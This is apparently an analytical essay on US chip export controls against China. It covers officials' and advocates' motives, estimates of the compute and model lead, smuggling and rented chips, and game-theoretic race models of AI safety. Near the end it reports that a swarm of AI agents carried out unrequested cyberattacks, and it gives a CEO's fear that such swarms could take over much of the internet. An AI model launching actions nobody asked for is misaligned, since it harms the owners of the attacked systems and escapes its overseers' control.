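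So at least one senior official saw the nuclear argument as partly a matter of presentation and cared more about general progress in AI. This does not show that concern about accidents was the hidden reason for the controls. When Schneider asked how much the possibility of radical, science-fiction futures had influenced policy, Chhabra talked about coding and cyberattacks. He said Anthropic had a demonstration suggesting that someone could repeat the Equifax breach, a huge theft of consumer data, for less than 50 cents' worth of AI use. He was also speaking three years after the events, by which time he was Anthropic's head of national security policy.

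Officials also disagreed with each other. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, recalls that the White House pushed to restrict more items while the Commerce Department wanted a more tailored policy. Near the end of Biden's term, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and called export controls "speed bumps". A short delay could still be useful to someone who wanted only a year or two, but Raimondo was not making that argument.

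*Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) describes Biden's overall approach as strategic competition "with an eye toward coexistence". The official record on chips fits that description better than it fits a policy of buying time for safety.

### What advocates said before DeepSeek

Amodei had publicly supported keeping chips from rivals well before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States must secure the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers, to stay ahead and keep the technology from bad actors. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called for a coalition of democracies to block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries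 that supported it.

Those are arguments for limiting access and for a democratic lead. Amodei did not say in either case that the lead would give American developers time to be careful. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he had thought for a long time that keeping the United States ahead was very important, and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". He had already discussed the lead in the testimony and the essay, but his explanation of how it could be reconciled with his worries about racing was new. Readers cannot confirm from his published work that he had held this view for years, as he said.

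Some researchers who worked on the controls had no obvious connection with the safety argument. Saif Khan, for example, supported export controls on grounds of security and leverage. He studied the chip industry at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, before he joined the Biden administration. CSET's list of his work includes a paper arguing that the countries best able to design, make and buy advanced chips have key advantages in new technologies, and that the United States and its allies had considerable leverage. In a CSET profile, he said he wanted controls that would achieve their security goals with as little collateral damage as possible.

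Others were interested in chips as a way to govern AI in general. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted and withheld, and only a few companies can make the best ones. They treated export controls as one possible use of this power, alongside tracking large training runs and giving more compute to beneficial projects, so one could accept their argument and still think the China controls were a mistake. They also warned that compute regulation could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

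In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that manufacturers build enforcement mechanisms into AI chips. They hoped these would let the government aim its export controls more precisely. BIS had asked for something similar three months earlier.

Many people who campaigned about AI risk in these years took no position on the chip rules. The best-known appeal, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked for oversight of large pools of computing power but did not mention China, so signing it did not imply a view on the export controls.

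The controls met some opposition on the ground that they might make conflict more likely, which later became an important safety objection. Of the 43 relevant comments BIS received on the 2022 rule, one asked the government to strengthen ties and cooperate more with China to reduce the risk of war. BIS did not name the commenter, who may not have been thinking about AI safety. BIS replied that the government did look for areas of cooperation, but would also act to keep American technology from helping the Chinese military.

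### Support after DeepSeek

The arguments for the controls became more forceful and specific in 2025. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's success made the controls "more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line 404 Media used for its headline, *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. A few days later, he told ChinaTalk that the United States should also ban the H20. He thought H20s might have helped with the second stage of making R1, which mixed training with inference, and new models were increasingly relying on inference.

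Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March. In April Tim Fist, by then at the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, argued in an interview that controls on the H20 were overdue (summarised in TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher*, 2025). He wanted a government team to look for bottlenecks in AI six months ahead and act before companies could stockpile.

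These statements show who supported tighter controls in 2025. They are poor evidence of why anybody supported the 2022 rule, because by then DeepSeek had given people new reasons to care about chips and changed what they thought Chinese developers could do.

### Jobs, grants and commercial interests

Some people moved between the institutes, the government and the companies. Khan went from CSET to the National Security Council, where he worked on semiconductors and AI, and then advised the commerce secretary on AI policy. He later joined the Institute for Progress, according to its page *Saif Khan*. Chhabra went from the National Security Council to Anthropic.

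There was also a financial link. CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the Center for AI Safety and had made AI risk one of its main causes.

Research from CSET probably informed the controls, because Khan knew the chip supply chain in detail and then held government jobs in which he could use that knowledge. His career does not show that he or his colleagues wanted the controls for safety reasons, and the CSET work described above gives other reasons. The grant shows that a foundation worried about AI risk paid for research on AI and security, but not what it wanted the researchers to conclude about China. Chhabra joined Anthropic after he left government, so working there cannot have influenced his part in the 2022 rule, though it may affect how he describes it now.

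Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping DeepSeek short of chips is easier to see. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek might now belong in that group. He also said that a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90 percent of how much it mattered as a competitor. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google, so it has less to lose from a quarrel with Nvidia than a company that relies on Nvidia alone. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since the controls reduce its sales in China.

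The timing counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that Amodei supported controls to protect Anthropic from DeepSeek. When he urged the Senate to secure the supply chain in July 2023, DeepSeek had only just been founded and was no threat to Anthropic's business. He might still have expected Chinese competition in general. Rivalry may also have made him more outspoken in 2025, when Anthropic's customers could choose a Chinese company's model instead.

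## How large a lead have the controls produced?

By 2026 the United States had roughly five to ten times as much AI compute as China, depending on whether one counts chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad. The best public American models were about four to eight months ahead on most measures, a smaller lead than the compute ratio would suggest. The controls produced part of the compute lead, but American companies would have had a lead without them.

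### Counting the chips

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, which understates the H20's value for inference.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Epoch estimated sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips, then divided them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch's later *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself.

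ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total compute available to Chinese developers. Its middle estimate in spring 2026 was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from the compute needed to train and run China's models, and got nearly the same answer. The two did not compare notes until they had finished. Even so, ChinaTalk was confident only that the number was right to within a factor of ten.

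The table uses ChinaTalk's middle estimates and assumes the United States has 72 percent of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The last column applies the lead-time formula, with training compute growing fourfold a year.

| Chips counted as China's | H100-equivalents | US advantage | Lead from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million | 10.6 to 1 | 20 months |
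| All chips in China, including smuggled ones | 1.82 million | 7.9 to 1 | 18 months |
| All chips in China, plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 5.1 to 1 | 14 months |

People often say that the American advantage is about 10 to 1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) gives a range of 9 to 12, without showing the calculation. That range is close to the first row, which ignores smuggling and renting. The choice of row matters because Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing chip exports only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1. His proposal would allow sales under the first row's estimate but not under the second's.

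Even lawful sales are uncertain. Harithas, writing for CSIS, used industry data showing that China bought 790,000 A800s and H800s before the 2023 ban, while ChinaTalk put the number at about 237,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) listed known computing clusters instead of sales. It found 75 percent of their capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China in March 2025, but the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on China as a lower bound because so little is public.

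### How many months ahead are American models?

Epoch AI also combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0, and Qwen3-Max, released by the Chinese company Alibaba two months earlier, scored 145.3. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8.7-point difference between the two models equals about seven and a half months of progress at that rate.

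CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. It used a method from school testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results, with equal weight given to cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. By this measure, V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

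On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. It scored 97 percent on mathematics competition problems, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. But on an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so unpublished ones are probably a better guide. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

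The 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, found a much smaller difference, with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global (2026). The 2025 edition made this comparison using Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Two models can please voters about equally even when one is much better at difficult work. Converting a percentage lead into months also requires knowing how fast the leading score is rising.

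The gap seems to have narrowed during 2026. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that recent open models matched the cybersecurity skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages on Arena, and ranked above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

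Kimi K3 did less well at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder reports that it trailed American models by a wide margin, though CAISI based its score on only 41 tasks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that the new model overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match one closed American model but was still 11 or 12 points behind the best on that index.

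The lead in months may have narrowed partly because American developers were progressing faster and so took less time to cover the same gap in scores. Epoch AI found that the best open models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The difference in scores was still 8 points, about the same as between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

All these numbers also depend on how one matches Chinese models to American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored almost the same as a Google model that was eight months old and two points higher than an OpenAI model that was nearly a year old, so one could put its lag at eight months or nearly a year. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth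 line to each country's results, as CAISI does. No method can include unreleased models, so the real American lead could be longer.

A lead of four to eight months is far short of the two years Amodei discusses. The six months of extra safety work he describes would use up most or all of it.

### Why does so much compute buy so few months?

The formula gives a lead of 14 to 20 months, two or three times what most of the tests show. Individual models can differ from the formula's prediction by much more. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model. Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for Grok 4, imply that xAI used about 100 times as much training compute as Alibaba. By the formula, that should be worth a lead of more than three years, but Grok 4 scored only two points higher, which is less than two months of progress.

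One reason is that training takes a small share of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V3, the model on which the company built R1, took 3.4 × 10^24 operations. If each H100-class chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 2,000 chips could have done this in seven weeks. Those chips would equal about a thousandth of the compute in China at the end of 2025. The American total is also less concentrated than it looks. Epoch argues that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, although Anthropic and OpenAI are adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

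Followers also save compute by learning from leaders. Researchers publish many of their methods, and developers who release their weights let others study and adapt the model. Even when a company keeps a method secret, competitors learn from its success that the goal is possible, so they can run fewer experiments that fail.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can save still more. The Decoder's report gives it as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. A model might pick up general skills from a stronger model's answers but learn much less about software attacks if few of those answers cover them. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show how many months distillation saved Moonshot.

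The shortage of compute is easier to see when Chinese companies try to serve customers. A commentary from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis reports that Zhipu, a Beijing developer, cut new sign-ups for its coding service to 20 percent of their earlier level because its servers could not keep up. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. RAND expected this advantage to matter for the economy and technological leadership.

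The safety argument depends more on when each country's best model arrives than on how many customers its companies can serve. But the chips that serve customers could also run AI agents that do AI research. If developers use large numbers of these agents, a company with ten times the chips could run ten times as many, and a compute lead might then produce a longer lead in models than it has so far.

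### What DeepSeek shows

Both sides used DeepSeek's R1 as evidence because the company had good chips but still complained of having too few. It reportedly owned about 50,000. Amodei thought some had arrived before they were banned, some were types the United States had not yet banned, and some were probably smuggled.

ChinaTalk's figures show how many chips Chinese companies bought under each version of the rules. They bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, when they could buy them freely. Nvidia got round the first rule by slowing the links between chips, and over the following year Chinese companies bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. After October 2023 they bought 1.5 million H20s, which together provided only as much compute as 224,000 H100s, or twice as much as the H800s.

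DeepSeek reportedly trained V3 on H800s, so its success says little about the stricter rule that ended their sale in October 2023.

The shortage may have pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient, as critics of the controls argued, but V3's efficiency does not prove it. Training V3 took about a sixth of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, and its March 2025 version scored well above the GPT-4 of two years earlier. But if training costs were falling fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a developer anywhere could have expected to match GPT-4 for about a sixteenth of the cost by then.

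Supporters of the controls quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy, although he may have wanted more help from his own government.

DeepSeek's later work is a better test of the 2023 rule. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next-generation model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. The delay suggests that the controls slowed the company, though DeepSeek may have had reasons other than the controls for trying Huawei's chips.

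### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It allowed for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, and guessed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling had become public, which gave a middle estimate of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, and got 700,000.

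Estimates of smuggling depend heavily on a guess about how much of it is detected. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after American prosecutors charged people at Supermicro, a server manufacturer, with sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The prosecutors alleged that $510 million of it had reached China in April and May 2025. Trade records also suggest large flows. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

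At the prices in the largest smuggling cases, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost $10 billion to $12 billion. If Epoch is right, smugglers moved about as much over two years as Amodei had thought would be hard to hide, though nearly half of it has since become known.

Another large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), the company's history raises obvious questions. Three weeks after the United States banned chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, a new Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, but after winning a commitment from Alibaba, it raised billions of dollars and spent the money on chips.

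By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia had found the equivalent of 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch considered it possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes, and put Megaspeed on a no-ship list.

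McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after that. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number. His testimony therefore confirms that smuggling happens but does not help narrow Epoch's range.

### Rented chips

Renting may have given Chinese companies more compute than smuggling did. ChinaTalk's middle estimate of the rented compute is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, in a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Most of it is in Southeast Asia, including a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ChinaTalk worked from reports about known data centres and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none answered.

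These chips are often better than any that China can buy or make. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays should matter little, since the chips in a training run need fast links to each other but not to the engineers, who can be thousands of kilometres away. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, though these limits would restrict only some training data.

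Remote access therefore did much to weaken the controls, and it was mostly lawful until a November 2026 rule restricted large-scale renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the cloud companies do not publish the relevant figures, so outsiders cannot say how much of the gap between American and Chinese compute the new rule might restore.

### Chips made in China

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had made about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than three quarters of them by Huawei. AI Frontiers reports that the Trump administration expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. AI Frontiers also reports that Nvidia's H200 has 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time.

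Huawei's greater problem is quantity. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In that 2028 scenario, Epoch estimates that Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined difference of about a hundredfold.

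SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to work without the most advanced Western machines. Its most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips, according to the Asia Society commentary. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

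However, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips run popular models and have started to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

Some critics think the controls created this industry by forcing Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. They have a point about demand, since Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute after the United States stopped H20 sales in 2025. But the Asia Society commentary points out that China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since 2014, and IFP argues that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity rather than customers. If so, more orders cannot raise Huawei's output much in the short run, though they could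 over ten years by funding research and giving engineers experience with Chinese software.

### How much of the lead did the controls cause?

The United States would probably have had several times China's compute even without the chip controls, which began just as American technology companies started a major expansion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, largely because cloud companies built more data centres. Chinese companies had much less money to spend. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI developers earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

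By a rough calculation, limiting Chinese companies to H20s instead of H100s may have added one or two months to the lead. According to Epoch, Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 per H100, the price in one of Epoch's smuggling cases, the same money would have bought 720,000. China would then have had 2.3 million H100-equivalents at home instead of 1.8 million, and the formula would have given a lead of about 16 months instead of 18. The measured gap between models is about half as long as the formula suggests, or less, so the real difference might have been nearer to one month.

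This estimate could be too low, because Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. It could also be too high, because they would have had less reason to smuggle chips or buy from Huawei. The calculation leaves out the controls on chipmaking machines and memory, which may matter more over time because they limit what China can make for itself.

The model scores cannot show how large a lead the controls have produced. Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it does not include the gap before the controls. Chinese developers also kept chips they had already bought, which delayed the effect of each new rule. The complaints from DeepSeek and the overloaded servers at Zhipu are good evidence that a shortage of chips holds Chinese companies back, but they do not show how many months behind those companies would be if they could buy all the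 chips they could afford.

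## Does a country or company with a lead spend it on safety?

American developers could use part of a four-to-eight-month lead to be careful. So far they have mostly done so by holding back finished models, and there was little sign before November 2026 that they slowed the training of new ones. The simplest model of an AI race gives some reason to expect this, because the leader's caution depends on its distance from the nearest competitor, which for a leading American lab is usually another American lab.

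### A model of the trade-off

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

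A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the second team can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the second team then gets. To win instead, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it can expect just under s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

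s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Choosing less would only make its own AI more likely to fail. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

This matches the formula in the paper, which gives only a short argument for it. But the formula describes the safest stable outcome. The second team might cut its precautions further, to a level at which winning would leave it worse off than losing. The leader would then have to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and its safety level could end up anywhere between Δ and Δ/e.

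| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the first row, suppose the leader tried a safety level of 0.5. The second team could expect a payoff of 0.25 if it lost, but nearly 0.3 if it cut its safety to just under 0.3 and won, so it would overtake. Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, but doubling enmity as well cancels the gain. Only the second team's enmity matters here, so chip controls that lengthened the American lead would not make the leader any safer if they raised China's enmity in the same proportion.

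The model measures a lead by how much safety the second team would have to give up to draw level, and nobody knows how much time a lead of 0.2, for example, represents. The model also assumes that winning narrowly is as good as winning easily, so the leader spends its whole lead on safety. Amodei wanted to spend only a quarter of a two-year lead, and Sullivan wanted the lead to be as large as possible. A government that values the lead for its own sake will be less cautious than the model predicts.

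### The nearest rival is usually American

The lead in the formula is the gap between the first team and the second, regardless of country. Suppose the best American lab has a capability of 0.9, its closest American rival 0.8 and the best Chinese lab 0.5, and each has an enmity of 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Chip controls that lowered the Chinese lab's capability to 0.3 would not change the leader's safety.

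If a safety law made the two American labs move together, the leader's safety would depend on its 0.4 lead over the Chinese lab and could rise to 0.8. Export controls would then help too, because they would widen that lead to 0.6, which would allow full safety. This is close to Amodei's view that the United States needs both a safety law and export controls.

The controls could still help without a law if American labs minded losing to each other much less than a Chinese lab minded losing to any of them. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity but do not calculate its effect. If the American rival's enmity were 0.1 and the Chinese lab's were 1, competition from the Chinese lab would be what limited the leader's safety, and the controls would raise that safety from 0.4 to 0.6.

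American labs seem to mind losing to each other. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, described Anthropic as competing mainly with OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic was winning that race as it prepared to go public.

The economist Li Gan (2026) roughly quantifies this kind of competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab that goes faster keeps all the benefit of arriving early but counts only its own share of the added danger. Gan starts from a scenario in which three labs racing at full speed get through this period in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments by the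 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model's comparisons between scenarios are more useful than its absolute estimates.

| Case in Gan's model | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
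| Three labs under a common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

One lab acting carefully on its own would reduce the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one lab cut its research to the level of the unlimited rule, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring.

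Gan leaves out foreign competitors. If the fourth competitor is assumed to be a Chinese lab, controls that removed it from the race would cut the risk from 81 to 75 percent. A rule for the remaining three would reduce the risk far more, but China would have to stay behind while they slowed down. The unlimited rule adds more than four years, and even the 12-month version would exceed the lead that most tests show.

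A leader may hold back even when no rule requires it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Once the stronger firm's AI passes a steadily rising safety threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader goes some way past the threshold and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. In between, the firms may settle into either pattern. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

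The two models differ on whether it helps to know how far ahead a rival is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is less likely when teams know less about capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if everybody's capability is known and 50 percent if the teams do not even know their own. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pausing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The firms in their model watch and respond to each other, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once. Real labs do watch each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits them better.

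A lead also counts for less when the outcome of the race is uncertain, so the leader cannot assume that it has time to spare. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or stop. In the model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory if there is no technological uncertainty. As uncertainty grows, an advantage has less effect on who wins.

### What the labs did with their time

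Anthropic first delayed a model before the chip controls could have had any effect. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. The delay gave up Anthropic's chance to be first, and did not prevent a race, which OpenAI started.

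The clearest recent case is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic released it only to selected users. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that experts had believed were highly secure. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder calls the first public model in the Mythos class. The limited release therefore lasted about two months.

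During that time, people could patch software before anyone with an internet connection could use such a model to attack it. A lead over China helped, because a Chinese company with an equally strong model could have released it to everyone. Open models have recently taken longer than Anthropic's two months to match the cyber skills of the best closed models. Anthropic's lead over other American labs mattered for the same reason.

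But a lead in cyber skills also has military uses. The same Council on Foreign Relations article mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, but delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay development, because a lab can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic replied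 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made their safety commitments depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic's October 2024 policy said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allowed this if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. These policies concern any competitor, American or Chinese, so a lead over China would not by itself remove the competitive pressure they address.

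Over the summer of 2026, more people in the industry began asking for a slower pace. In August, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for the ability to pace development, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

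Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with the same access as employees, and that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI development. Karpf reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention pace.

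Two months later, Anthropic took some steps alone (summarised in Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law to set that wait at 60 to 90 days.

| Step by Anthropic | What it held back | For how long |
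|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Release | About 6 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | About 2 months |
| Next model, November 2026 | Training | At least 6 weeks |
| Waiting period, from November 2026 | Use in research on later models | 14 days per model |

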